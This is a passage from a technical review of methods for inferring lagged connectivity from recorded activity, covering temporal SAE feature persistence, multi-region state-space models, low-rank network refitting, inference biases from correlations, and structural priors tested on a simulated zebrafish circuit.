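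Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation vector into a predictable part, which an attention module computes from earlier tokens, and a new part, which a sparse code describes. Only the new part has to be uncorrelated over time. The method is motivated partly by the finding that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows steadily along a text, which is hard to reconcile with any model that fixes both the number of active features and B.

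Fitting edges to the new part alone would remove the order of concepts along with the persistence, because the attention module can learn that "affirmed" follows "appeals" as easily as it can learn that a legal text stays legal. The method also needs a large attention module, which had about 1.07 billion parameters when Luo and colleagues trained it for comparison with their own Persistent SAE. They report that the method explained 91% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 62% in Gemma-2-2B, against 93% and 73% for the Persistent SAE.

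### Persistence with known latent variables

The true sources of the text are unknown in all of these studies. To create a case where they are known, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A tree of hidden symbols generates each sentence. Each symbol produces a pair of symbols at the level below, so a symbol high in the tree governs a long stretch of tokens.

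They then measured the autocorrelation of each layer, which is the average dot product of its standardised activation vectors at two positions. In layer 4 it fell in steps at lags 2, 4 and 8, where the earlier position leaves the stretch governed by one of the hidden symbols. Hidden symbols that the layer represents at both positions accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation, depending on the lag. This lagged dependence arises without any influence between positions in the layer, and most of it comes from common drivers that the experimenters can identify.

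For real text, the researchers used SAE features in place of the hidden symbols and counted for how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active. They tested five models, including Pythia-160M, on the Pile and on Wikipedia text. Across the layers of each model, longer runs went with higher autocorrelation, and both generally increased with depth. Frequent features have longer runs by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the tokens within each sequence, which largely removed the increase in run length with depth. Some autocorrelation remained because each document has its own average activation, which raises the correlation at every lag. After they subtracted this average, the relation between autocorrelation and run length remained strong.

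Cagnetta and Acevedo also removed the direction of a persistent feature from the activations during one of its runs. In Pythia-160M, this lowered the average autocorrelation within the run by 12.2% on the Pile, compared with 0.7% for a feature that was active at the start but did not persist. In the larger models, a single feature accounted for about 3% to 7%. The calculation uses stored activations and does not rerun the network, so it shows which features contribute to the correlation but does not measure their effects on later tokens. They leave open whether autocorrelation predicts a network's response to small perturbations. On fixed text, that question makes sense only between layers.

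Removing a feature's direction still lowered the autocorrelation on the Pile by 7.0% to 9.4% when the comparison token came one to three tokens after the end of a run. The direction was still present in the activations, although the SAE recorded the feature as inactive. This matters for the edges in Pythia-160M because the SAE's record of a feature's past does not fully capture its persistence. In a regression, other features on the same topic can supply the missing information, as with a and b in the topic example.

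Comparing legal texts with and without "APPEALS" and "AFFIRMED" cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the texts differ in both topic and order. Two controls could distinguish between them. Joining sentences from different legal documents would keep the topic and the order within sentences but break the order across them. Joining legal sentences to sentences on other subjects would also remove the shared topic. An edge that reflects a grammatical relation, such as that between nationalities and nouns, should remain under both controls. An edge that reflects a shared topic should remain only under the first. An edge that reflects the procedural order of appeals and judgments should disappear under both, unless the two words are in the same sentence.

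## State-space models fitted to recurrent networks

In the lagged model that Song and colleagues fitted to language-model features, every lag needs its own coefficient. A state-space model uses memory instead. It assumes a hidden state z(t) that evolves by a learned rule, and it treats the recorded activations y(t) as readings of that state:

z(t) = f(z(t−1), c(t)) + w(t),
y(t) = D z(t) + noise.

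Here c(t) is any known input, w(t) is noise in the state, and D is a matrix of weights. A single coefficient in the rule can spread an effect over many lags, as in the state-space layers of some language models.

A recurrent network is itself a state-space model, with its vector of activations as the state. Neuroscientists developed the models in this section for brain recordings but tested several of them on artificial recurrent networks they had trained to perform a task. The networks are small, with at most 128 units per region, but their connections are known.

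### Messages between groups of units

To study influence between groups of units, such as the neurons of different brain regions, one gives each group its own state. The state of group k follows

zₖ(t) = fₖ(zₖ(t−1)) + messages from the other groups + input + noise,

and the units of group k depend only on zₖ(t).

This separation matters because a hidden state is not unique. A linear system has infinitely many state-space descriptions of the smallest possible size, as Dowling and Savin (2025), in *Nonlinear Multiregion Neural Dynamics with Parametric Impulse Response Communication Channels*, note. Suppose a state has two entries, z₁ and z₂, with self-connections of 0.9 and 0.5 and no connection between them. One can describe the same system by u = z₁ + z₂ and z₂. Then

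u(t) = 0.9 u(t−1) − 0.4 z₂(t−1),

so an inhibitory connection has appeared, although the recordings are the same once D changes to match. If z₁ and z₂ belong to different groups, the model rules out this substitution, because the units of the first group would then depend on the state of the second. Recordings can therefore provide evidence about whether one group affects another even when they leave the connections inside each group undetermined.

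### Delay and duration from an impulse response

The impulse response of a linear filter is its output after a single pulse of input. Dowling and Savin's model, MRDS-IR, puts such a filter between each pair of groups. The filter has a state γ of its own:

γ(t) = A γ(t−1) + B z_source(t−1),
message to the target at step t = C γ(t−1).

A pulse in the source enters the filter one step later and reaches the target one step after that, so the shortest possible lag is 2. At lag k, the effect has the strength C Aᵏ⁻² B. MRDS-IR restricts A in a way that makes every filter a sum of damped oscillations. For example, an oscillation that shrinks by a factor of 0.8 and turns by 30 degrees at each step can give this response:

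| Lag | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The message has a delay, peaking at lag 4, and a duration of several steps. With one oscillation per filter, a long delay always comes with a long duration. To represent a pulse that arrives all at once after 25 steps, the filter needs roughly one state entry per step of delay, and the restriction on A means it can only approximate the pulse.

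Dowling and Savin first generated data from a three-group system that matched their model, with 1,000 trials of 200 steps each. The fit recovered the timing of the filters and set the unused filters close to zero. The filter strengths had arbitrary units because nothing fixes the scale of a hidden state.

In a harder test, the researchers trained a recurrent network with three regions of 128 units to integrate signals over time. The messages inferred by MRDS-IR matched the true currents between regions with R² values of 0.95, 0.63 and 0.88 on three channels. CURBD, an older method that fits a recurrent network directly to the recorded units, scored 0.63, 0.03 and 0.82 and also found messages on channels that the network did not use. In a two-region network trained to produce rhythms, MRDS-IR scored 0.96, against 0.79 for canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated combinations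 of units in two groups. The researchers also fitted MRDS-IR to recordings from two visual areas of a macaque, where they could check its predictions for held-out neurons but not its inferred messages.

These scores compare the messages and not the lags. The integration task required region 2 to begin its response 25 steps after region 1 had finished, but the target's own dynamics can produce a delay as well as the channel can. The same is true of duration. Compare a target that remembers a brief message with a target that has no memory and receives a long one:

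x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + s(t−1),
x(t) = s(t−1) + 0.9 s(t−2) + 0.81 s(t−3) + …

A target unit that retains its own past state can produce the same recordings as a memoryless target whose input arrives through a channel with memory. Adding noise to the target alone distinguishes the two systems, because the noise persists in the first and vanishes after one step in the second. A trained network usually has no such noise, so a state-space model fitted to its activations may attribute the target's memory to the channel.

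### How MR-LFADS works

MR-LFADS, the method of Liu and colleagues, represents each region by a recurrent network called a generator:

gᵢ(t) = GRU(gᵢ(t−1), messages to region i at t, uᵢ(t)).

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its old state it keeps. The model computes the predicted activity rᵢ(t) of the region's units from gᵢ(t).

The message from region j to region i is a random vector whose mean is a linear function of rⱼ(t). The inferred input uᵢ(t) represents signals from unrecorded regions. Additional GRUs estimate it from region i's activity up to step t, without the later activity that DLAG uses.

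With no further restriction, the inferred inputs could account for all the activity, and the model would have no use for messages. Training therefore maximises

accuracy of reconstruction − βᵤ × information in the inputs − βₘ × information in the messages,

together with a similar penalty on the starting state. The information terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far each inferred distribution departs from a fixed one that is the same for every trial. These penalties are the model's information bottlenecks. Liu and colleagues propose making βᵤ ten times as large as βₘ, so that the model infers an outside input only if no recorded region can supply the same signal. The penalties also push unused messages towards zero, which is why the average size of a message can serve as a measure of communication.

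MR-LFADS estimates messages but not delays. It computes the message at step t from the source's predicted activity at step t. Taken literally, this is circular when two regions send each other messages, so an implementation presumably uses the previous step for at least one of them. If a signal takes several steps to arrive, one of the generators has to hold it in memory. To get a lag graph, one would have to send a pulse through one region of the fitted model and record when the others respond.

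### Tests on 37 simulated networks

Liu and colleagues simulated 37 networks, each made of several recurrent modules trained together on a task. They added a little noise to the units at every step and recorded every unit. The comparison included three existing methods. Reduced-rank regression predicts one region's activity from a few linear combinations of another's. In mp-srSLDS, each region's state switches between linear rules. *Modeling state-dependent communication between brain regions with switching nonlinear dynamical systems* (Karniol-Tambour, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced MR-SDS, which allows nonlinear rules.

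One score is the cosine similarity between the sizes of the inferred messages and the true pattern of communication, which equals 1 for a perfect match. Poor answers can also score well. If three of six possible connections exist and are equally strong, a model that assigns the same strength to all six still scores 0.71. The other score is the R² for predicting the true messages from the inferred ones. The paper shows the scores as box plots and gives p-values for the comparisons across random networks.

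The first network had three regions of 64 units. Each region received a private stimulus, passed it on to another region two steps later, and had to retain the last five steps of everything it received. MR-LFADS found the correct connections without access to the stimuli. Its messages encoded the signal that arrived at each step and not older signals, although those would have helped reconstruct the activity. The researchers gave mp-srSLDS, MR-SDS and a variant of MR-LFADS all three stimuli as inputs to every region. These models reconstructed the regions' activity partly or entirely from the stimuli and underused the messages between regions.

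Someone who studies a trained network can avoid this failure without inferring any inputs, because they know where each input enters the network and can supply it to that region only.

Reduced-rank regression is the only method in the comparison with an explicit delay for each pair of regions. Cross-validation found the configured delays of 2 steps in the first network and 0 in the second, but the content of the regression's messages in the first network still had the wrong timing. For the random networks, the researchers supplied the true delay.

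The second network shows most clearly that a model can fit activity well and still infer the wrong connections. Region P passed a stimulus to region D, which added it up over time to reach a decision. A model can reproduce this activity equally well if P does the adding and sends D the running total. Liu and colleagues built two more variants of MR-LFADS, one that computes messages from the hidden generator state and one that computes them from the intermediate layer between that state and the predicted activity. All three versions reconstructed the activity about equally well, but only the one that computes messages from predicted activity avoided a false connection from D back to P. The other two inferred that connection and also included the running total in the messages from P.

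The researchers traced this error to parts of the intermediate layer that barely affect the predicted activity. Since the recordings hardly constrain those parts, the model can use them to do the target's computation in the source. Computing messages from predicted activity ties the messages to something the recordings do constrain.

The remaining 35 networks had three or four regions with random connections, and their tasks involved decisions, working memory or matching two stimuli. MR-LFADS recovered the pattern of communication more accurately than all three existing methods (p ≤ 0.01), but its advantage over the variant based on generator states was not significant (p = 0.12). It was the only model that ranked among the best on both measures of message content, which were how well the inferred messages predict the true ones and vice versa.

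These are the most extensive tests of inferred communication on trained artificial networks in this literature, but the added noise made the problem easier because it gave each region its own variation.

### A test with real interventions

Liu and colleagues also fitted MR-LFADS to recordings from five regions of a mouse's brain. They left out the trials in which the experimenters had used light to silence one of these regions, in motor cortex. When they set all messages from that region to zero, the fitted model correctly predicted which of the other four regions would change the most and which the least. A random guess would get both right one time in 12, so this result alone is moderate evidence for the inferred messages.

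The method can still infer communication between two regions that only share a common driver, and the penalties make this error more likely. Suppose an unrecorded region sends a signal to region 1 and, two steps later, to region 2. If the penalty is 10 for each inferred input and 1 for each message, then inferring both inputs adds a penalty of 20. Inferring an input to region 1 and a message from region 1 to region 2 adds only 11, so the fitted model will include the false message if region 1's activity contains enough of the signal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that passive recordings cannot resolve such cases, and they suggest using the method mainly to choose which interventions to try.

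### Refitting a low-rank network from its own activity

MR-LFADS and the networks that tested it have different equations. One can also fit a recurrent network to the activity of another with the same equations, in what researchers call a teacher-student test. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, did this for networks of the form

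τ dx/dt = −x + J φ(x) + noise, with J = M Nᵀ.

Here x lists the activity of n units, τ sets the speed, and J holds the connections. M and N have n rows but only a few columns, and the number of columns is the rank R. If the noise acts only along the columns of M, the activity is always x = M z, where z has just R entries and follows

τ dz/dt = −z + Nᵀ φ(M z) + noise.

This is a state-space model with a small hidden state, z. Pals and colleagues fitted it by sequential Monte Carlo, which tracks many candidate paths of z at once. At each step, the procedure copies the paths that match the recordings well, drops many of the others, proposes a next state for each remaining path, then weights the paths by how well they predict the new data.

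One rank-2 teacher was trained to oscillate and simulated with a high level of noise. The student recovered both the oscillation and the noise level. It also recovered the oscillation from simulated spike counts, though possibly shifted and rescaled. Another rank-2 teacher had learned to remember an angle using an approximate ring of fixed points, and the student reproduced this ring.

A fitted model can recover a network's dynamics without recovering its connections, because many different connection matrices can produce exactly the same activity. For example, if φ is the identity function and M is known, the equation for z depends on N only through the R × R matrix NᵀM. With 100 units and rank 2, the dynamics therefore determine only four numbers, while N has 200 entries.

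A nonlinear φ narrows the choice of weights to the extent that the units respond differently from one another. If two units have the same row in M, their activity is always identical, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. With 100 units following two hidden variables, near-copies are hard to avoid. A student can therefore model accurately what the teacher does but poorly predict the effect of silencing one of the teacher's units. Independent noise in every unit would make the copies' activity differ, but it would also violate the assumption that reduces the network to z.

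### Strong correlations and slightly wrong models

When the equations of the fitted model are not exactly right, more data doesn't correct the inferred connections. *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020, preprint) reports that in simulated neural circuits, even sophisticated algorithms tend to infer connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but unconnected. This happens even with large amounts of data from every neuron in the circuit, so unrecorded neurons cannot be the cause. The error comes from a mismatch between the circuit's true dynamics and the dynamics the algorithm assumes.

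A small regression shows why the correlation matters so much. Let unit c copy unit b with a delay of one step. Unit a has no connection to c but is correlated with b, perhaps because it drives b. The fitted model assumes that c receives the recorded value of b, but the recording differs slightly from what c receives. This could happen if neurons respond to each other's spikes while the experimenter records a smoothed rate. If a and b each have a variance of 1 and the discrepancy has a variance of 0.1, unlimited data give these results:

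| Correlation of a and b | Fitted edge b → c (correct value 1) | Fitted edge a → c (correct value 0) | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

When a and b have a correlation of 0.99, a tracks b more closely than the recording of b does, so the regression attributes most of b's effect to a. If a drives b, a's indirect effect through b then looks direct. The fit also improves as the inferred edges become less accurate, so choosing the model with the highest R² does not prevent this error.

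Connectivity inference is especially prone to bias in strongly recurrent networks because their feedback makes many units rise and fall together. Das and Fiete suggest recording a network while injecting strong noise or after pushing it far from its usual activity. A suppressive input to many neurons at once might be enough, according to *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (Fiete Lab, 2020). *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Medical Xpress, 2020) indicates that even a simple method might infer connections better from such recordings than a sophisticated one does from ordinary recordings.

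In the regression, noise that lowered the correlation from 0.99 to 0.3 would reduce the false edge from 0.83 to 0.03. Noise is easy to add to every unit of an artificial network. Fitting the network's own equations to its neurons would also avoid the mismatch, but this is of little use when the weights are already known. Attention heads summarised by one number, and groups of neurons, have no exact equation to fit, so some mismatch is inevitable.

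### Units missing from the recording

Unrecorded units can make a network without feedback appear to have it. Suppose a signal passes along a chain of 20 unrecorded units, one step at a time, and a recorded unit adds up the activity of all 20. If the signal's values are independent from step to step, each value of the recorded unit shares 19 of its 20 terms with the next, so successive values have a correlation of 0.95.

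A state-space model with a single hidden entry then fits a self-connection of about 0.95. This describes a unit that maintains its own activity, but the real network has no feedback. After a pulse in the signal, the real unit responds at full strength for 20 steps and then stops, whereas the fitted unit's response fades gradually, to 36% of its initial strength after 20 steps. Setting the recorded unit by hand distinguishes the two most clearly, because the change persists in the fitted model but has no later effect in the real network.

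A larger hidden state would describe the 20-step response better, but it need not resemble the chain, since many hidden states produce the same recordings. In a trained network, an experimenter can avoid this problem by recording every neuron. The problem remains with SAE features, because the reconstruction always leaves out part of the activations.

### Connections from fast correlations

*Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) shows that under certain conditions one can recover connections from the activity of only some of a network's neurons, without knowing the network's exact equations. The method relies on the smoothing at each connection. A spike causes a gradual change in the receiving neuron, so fast fluctuations pass through less easily than slow ones. An indirect path through a third neuron smooths the signal twice.

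In the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons of their simulation, the effect of a direct connection falls with frequency ω as ω^(−3/2) and that of a two-step path as ω⁻³. At ten times the frequency, the direct effect is about 32 times weaker and the indirect one 1,000 times weaker. At high frequencies, the correlation between neurons i and j therefore comes almost entirely from the direct connections between them:

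Cᵢⱼ ≈ Vᵢⱼ Cⱼⱼ + Cᵢᵢ Vⱼᵢ*.

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the spike trains of neurons i and j at a given frequency, Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ describe each neuron's own fluctuations, and Vᵢⱼ is the effective connection from j to i. The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses time. This distinguishes j's influence on i from i's influence on j, because each neuron can affect only the other's future.

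A common driver has to pass through two connections, one to each neuron, and so its contribution also disappears at high frequencies.

Wakhloo and Mizera simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, with one in ten possible connections present and delays of 0.75 to 5 milliseconds. They used 5.6 hours of spikes from 150 of the excitatory and 50 of the inhibitory neurons. For each pair, they searched for the delay in each direction and fitted a smooth curve to the effect after that delay, using frequencies from about 8 to 500 hertz. The result is close to a lagged edge, with a delay, a strength and a duration.

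They then compared the estimated total effect over the first 10 milliseconds with its true value. The correlation between estimated and true strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. The inhibitory connections were on average four times as strong, which probably explains much of the difference. These correlations measure how accurately the strengths were estimated, not the delays. The strengths are effective strengths, which include how readily the receiving neuron responds.

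The theory behind the method requires several conditions:

- The network is large, and each connection is weak.
- The connections consist of a random part and a simple, low-rank part.
- The activity is stationary and asynchronous, meaning that its statistics stay the same and the neurons do not fluctuate together as a population.
- Fluctuating outside inputs are independent across neurons, or come from other spiking cells through connections that smooth them.
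- The connections have a delay and smooth their input strongly enough for indirect effects to disappear first.

The recording must also be long and precise enough to measure small correlations between fast fluctuations. The 5.6-hour recording is about a million times as long as the neurons' 20-millisecond membrane time constant.

This result is consistent with Das and Fiete's. In an asynchronous network of n neurons, correlations between neurons are of the order of 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons, so the network lacks the strong correlations that produce false connections. The collective bursts that made Capone and colleagues' strength estimates inaccurate do correlate neurons strongly.

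Trained networks often perform their tasks through collective activity, such as the oscillations in the low-rank teacher networks of Pals and colleagues. Wakhloo and Mizera point out that the same network can show collective dynamics with one set of inputs and stay stationary with another, and that their equations apply only to recordings of the stationary state. An experimenter might therefore have to infer the connections from recordings made while the network is not performing its task.

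In ordinary recurrent networks, frequency does not separate direct from indirect paths, because the networks update in whole steps and a connection without additional memory passes fast and slow changes equally well. The spiking networks of Queant and colleagues are a better match because their membrane potentials smooth the input. But a spoken command drives many neurons in these networks together, so one would have to replace the command with steady, independent noise before recording.

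## Known graphs and priors as constraints

A lagged model of 100 units with 20 lags has 100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 coefficients, counting each unit's effects on itself. If a wiring diagram permits only 5% of the pairs, 500 pairs remain and the count falls to 10,000. If the diagram also gives the lag of each connection, the count falls to 500.

Each target unit has its own regression, with 2,000 coefficients in the full model, an average of 100 when only the permitted pairs are included, and an average of 5 when their lags are also known. A recording of fewer than 2,000 steps cannot determine the full model. With 2,500 steps, independent predictors of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the standard error of a coefficient is about 0.045 in the full model and 0.020 in both smaller ones. Knowing the lags therefore adds little precision once the pairs are known, but it prevents false edges. If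 each of the 500 permitted pairs has a real effect at one lag, testing every coefficient at the 1% level gives about 2,000 false edges in the full model, 95 with the permitted pairs and none with known lags.

These gains require a correct diagram. The ways of building prior knowledge into a model differ mainly in what happens when it is wrong.

### Masks and weighted penalties

A structural mask multiplies each coefficient by a fixed 0 or 1:

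Aᵢⱼ(τ) = Mᵢⱼ(τ) Bᵢⱼ(τ).

The fit adjusts B, and M removes the forbidden edges, such as those within a transformer layer on fixed text. A mask that permits too much only makes the estimates noisier. A mask that forbids a real edge creates a bias that more data cannot correct. Suppose

y(t) = 0.6 s(t−1) + noise,

and a third unit c has no effect on y but a correlation of 0.8 with s. All three have variance 1. If the mask forbids the edge from s but permits one from c, the regression gives c a coefficient of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. One can detect the mistake by comparing the prediction errors with the forbidden sources. Here the errors still have a covariance of 0.22 with s(t−1), and with a correct mask and no hidden drivers it would be zero.

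A weighted penalty discourages edges without forbidding them. The fit minimises

½ × mean squared error + λ Σ wᵢⱼ |Aᵢⱼ(τ)|,

with a small weight wᵢⱼ where a connection is known and a large one elsewhere. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by λwᵢⱼ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.1 and weights of 0.2 and 3, that is 0.02 for a known connection and 0.3 for any other. A real edge of 0.6 that is missing from the diagram shrinks to 0.3, and one of 0.25 disappears. The opposite mistake lets noise through. A chance coefficient of 0.05 survives as 0.03 if the diagram wrongly lists the connection. Longer recordings correct both errors only if the researcher also lowers λ as the data grow, slowly enough that chance coefficients still fall below the threshold.

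### Edge probabilities

A third approach assigns each edge a probability πᵢⱼ before seeing the data. The model writes the coefficient as zᵢⱼBᵢⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is 1 with probability πᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. After the data, the odds in favour of the edge are

[πᵢⱼ / (1 − πᵢⱼ)] × K,

where K is the probability of the data with the edge divided by their probability without it.

Data can overcome any prior probability other than 0 or 1, but some wrong priors take much longer to correct than others. For a real edge that explains 1% of the target's variance, a standard large-sample approximation gives even odds after about 650 steps if the prior probability was 0.5, and after about 1,700 if it was 0.01. For an absent edge, the Bayes factor K in favor of the edge falls only as one over the square root of the number of steps, so reaching even odds from a prior probability of 0.99 takes about 10,000 steps.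 A diagram that confidently lists too many connections is therefore harder to correct than one that lists too few.

### Bounds on delays and signs

A delay bound sets Aᵢⱼ(τ) to zero outside a range of lags. A softer version makes some lags more probable than others, for instance

P(τ) ∝ exp(−(τ − mᵢⱼ)² / 2s²),

where mᵢⱼ is the expected lag and s the uncertainty. If the true lag is 6 and the bound is 5, the effect disappears when the source's values are independent from step to step, and can otherwise show up at a shorter lag with the wrong strength. Many estimated lags at the upper limit suggest that the limit is too low. With the softer prior, an expected lag of 3 and s = 1, lag 3 starts out 90 times as probable as lag 6, but enough data can reverse that.

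One can also restrict how an effect varies over lags. Kodama and Loparo (2025), in *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, use smooth filters,

Aᵢⱼ(τ) = Σ_b Wᵢⱼ_b φ_b(τ),

where each φ_b is a fixed hump covering several lags. Four humps in place of 20 separate lags would reduce the 200,000 coefficients to 40,000. This suits neurons whose effects rise and fade gradually. It would blur an attention head that copies from exactly five tokens back, because the fit would spread the effect over neighbouring lags.

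Smoothness alone does not recover a graph. Kodama and Loparo simulated 300 spiking neurons, three of which had unusually strong outgoing connections, and fitted these filters to about a million spikes without using the wiring as a constraint. The squared correlation between inferred and true connections was 0.262. Neuroformer, a transformer trained on the same spikes, gave 0.110 when they used its attention weights as estimates of the connections.

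A sign constraint has the form

Aᵢⱼ(τ) = sⱼ Bᵢⱼ(τ), with Bᵢⱼ(τ) ≥ 0,

where sⱼ is +1 or −1. Modellers of brains often give each neuron a single sign, because most neurons either excite or inhibit all their targets. A neuron in an artificial network can do both, so the sign has to belong to the connection. Even then it holds only for direct effects, since a path through an unrecorded unit has the product of two signs. A wrong sign acts like a wrong mask. If the model requires the effect of s on y to be negative, the fit sets it to zero and gives c the same false 0.48.

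### Sparsity and low rank

Without a diagram, one can still assume that the graph has few edges. The usual sparsity penalty is the weighted penalty with every weight equal to 1, and it removes weak edges whether or not they are real. A top-k rule keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. If it keeps 15% of all pairs but only 5% of all pairs are connected, at least two thirds of the inferred edges are false.

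A different simplifying assumption is that the connection matrix has low rank, as in the networks of Pals and colleagues. The matrix is then J = MNᵀ, where M and N have only a few columns. A matrix for 200 units has 40,000 entries, but at rank 5, M and N together have only 2,000. Low-rank matrices describe activity that follows a few shared patterns, but most of them have no zeros, so assuming low rank provides little help in deciding which pairs of units are connected.

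*JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a simulated chaotic network of 200 units and rank 5, driven by several kinds of input. The method computes a connection matrix for each trial from a short list of learned numbers. A version restricted to rank 5 and an unrestricted one both reproduced the activity well, but the unrestricted version did substantially worse when the researchers used the average settings for one kind of input to predict activity under another. They had given the restricted version the true rank, so this shows the benefit of a correct assumption. The method also recovered an approximate ring of fixed points in a network trained on a memory task, which is evidence about the dynamics but not about individual connections.

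The low-rank assumption fails badly for a network that passes signals from unit to unit. If each of 100 units in a ring copies the previous one, the influence matrix has only 100 non-zero entries but rank 100. The best rank-5 approximation captures 5% of the total squared strength.

### Where the graph comes from in a trained network

For neurons, the graph comes from the weights. A recurrent network's weight matrix gives the direct edges, and a spiking network with trained delays also gives their lags. But ordinary training leaves nearly every weight non-zero, so a mask that permits every non-zero weight excludes almost nothing within a block of connections. The 5% example applies to networks that were pruned or designed to be sparse. In a dense network, it is better to put a heavier penalty on edges with small weights than to mask them out.

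No weights run between learned features, so a graph between them has to be derived. One way combines the dictionary directions with the model's weights. Let dⱼ be the direction that source feature j writes and eᵢ the direction that target feature i in a later layer reads. Ignoring the neurons and normalisation steps in between, the direct effect through attention head h at a lag of k tokens is

αₕ(t, t−k) × eᵢᵀ Oₕ Vₕ dⱼ.

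Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's fixed weight matrices, and αₕ(t, t−k) is its attention from token t to token t−k. If the fixed matrices contribute a factor of 0.5, an attention of 0.8 gives an effect of 0.4 in one sentence, and an attention of 0.01 gives 0.005 in another. The fixed weights can therefore help us choose which pairs of units to permit, but the lag depends on the text. Averaging the attention at each distance over many texts gives a reasonable prior on lags. For example, a lag of 1 is much more probable if the head nearly always attends to the previous token.

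Choosing the permitted pairs requires a threshold, because the fixed part is almost never exactly zero. Random directions in 768 dimensions have inner products with a typical size of 0.036. Two dictionaries of 3,072 features each form 9.4 million pairs, and about 25,000 of these would have inner products more than three times that size by chance. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with virtual weights.

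The other way is attribution, which computes how much each active feature contributes to each later one on a particular input. The resulting graph omits any feature that is inactive on that input, so a mask built from English prompts would forbid edges that matter only in French. Pooling many prompts helps. The share of prompts in which an edge appears can then serve as the edge's prior probability, though it should never be exactly zero. The prompts should also differ from the texts used to fit the lags, because otherwise the same coincidence can put an edge in the graph and then appear to confirm it.

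### A simulated zebrafish with known connections

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tests the value of a known graph on simZFish, a simulation of a young zebrafish with a body, eyes and a brain circuit. The simulation's developers built the circuit by hand from findings on real fish, so the test uses an artificial circuit but not a trained network.

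The recorded part has 36 units in three groups. Eight early units each receive one visual signal and follow

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + α v(t),

where v(t) is the visual signal after a nonlinear function has limited it to values between 0 and 1. The constant α is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 while the fish swims. Twenty-four middle units respond to the early units within the same step and have no memory. Four command units, which control swimming and turning, follow the middle units through a slower filter with a constant of 0.0005. Edges between groups thus have a lag of 0, and memory comes from edges of lag 1 from units to themselves. The study does not test whether a method can find longer lags.

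The researchers recorded 400,000 samples at 1-millisecond intervals while the fish saw moving stripes. Both eyes saw outward motion in one condition and inward motion in another. In the other two, one eye saw inward motion and the other outward. The researchers used three conditions for training and ordinary testing, and the fourth as a new stimulus.

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote and revised Python code for the rule that computes the next activity. A tree search of at most 500 candidate programs chose which one to revise next, based on their errors on held-out stretches of the familiar stimuli. Each candidate had to predict 256 steps, using its own predictions as input. The instructions included a warning that the test would contain unseen visual patterns.

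The search ran once without information about the circuit and once with a structural prior. The prior included a true-or-false table of the 192 possible connections from early to middle units, with no signs or strengths. It also described in words which group drives which, which units depend on their own past, and which effects happen within a step, so it specified lags as well as pairs. These rules allowed about a fifth of the 1,296 possible pairs. Nothing required the language model to follow the prior, but the best program multiplied its weights by the table.

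| Measure | Best model, no prior | Best model, with prior | Median of top 50, no prior | Median of top 50, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse-response error, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulse-response error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

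Activity ranges from 0 to 1, so the best model with the prior and the best model without it were both almost perfect on familiar stimuli. On the new stimulus, the error of the model without the prior was more than 500 times as large. The median errors differ by a factor of 28, which is a better guide to the typical benefit. The model with the lowest error on familiar stimuli did especially poorly on the new one.

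To measure connectivity, Lueckmann and colleagues computed each model's Jacobian with the inputs set to zero, averaged it over 11 states in which all units had the same value, and compared the average with the true circuit's Jacobian. The model without the prior largely missed the connections from early to middle units and instead used connections among the middle units, which do not exist in the true circuit. This mistake is easy to make because the early units change by at most 1% of the range per step, so a middle unit's last value predicts its next one very well. The model with the prior recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two groups, with similar relative strengths.

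The signs and strengths are stronger evidence than the 32-fold drop in connectivity error. Part of that drop comes from the prior itself, which rules out the false connections among middle units before fitting. The comparison also uses artificial states that may not occur in the recordings, so it partly measures extrapolation.

For the impulse responses, the researchers started the models with one unit or all units fully active and let the activity evolve for 256 steps. Activity in the best model without the prior oscillated, while activity in the one with the prior faded at nearly the correct rate and reproduced the difference between rest and swimming.

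Lueckmann and colleagues regard a low error on new stimuli as a strong sign that a model has learned the right mechanism. This holds between the two searches but less well within one. Among the top 50 models without the prior, the middle half had new-stimulus errors from 0.006 to 0.023 but connectivity errors only from 7.55 to 7.73, so the models that generalised better had connections about as wrong as the others. The new stimulus was also fairly similar to the training stimuli, since each eye had already seen both directions of motion and only the combination was new.

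The prior in this study was correct, every unit was recorded, and the recordings had no measurement noise. The search also received the table and the verbal description together, so the result does not separate their effects.

### Why the model also needed the sensory input

A correct graph would not have been enough to predict the recordings without the visual input. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the circuit's true equations with the visual input set to zero, and the predictions were worse than repeating the last value for all 256 steps. When they restored the visual input, the error fell to the limit of numerical precision.

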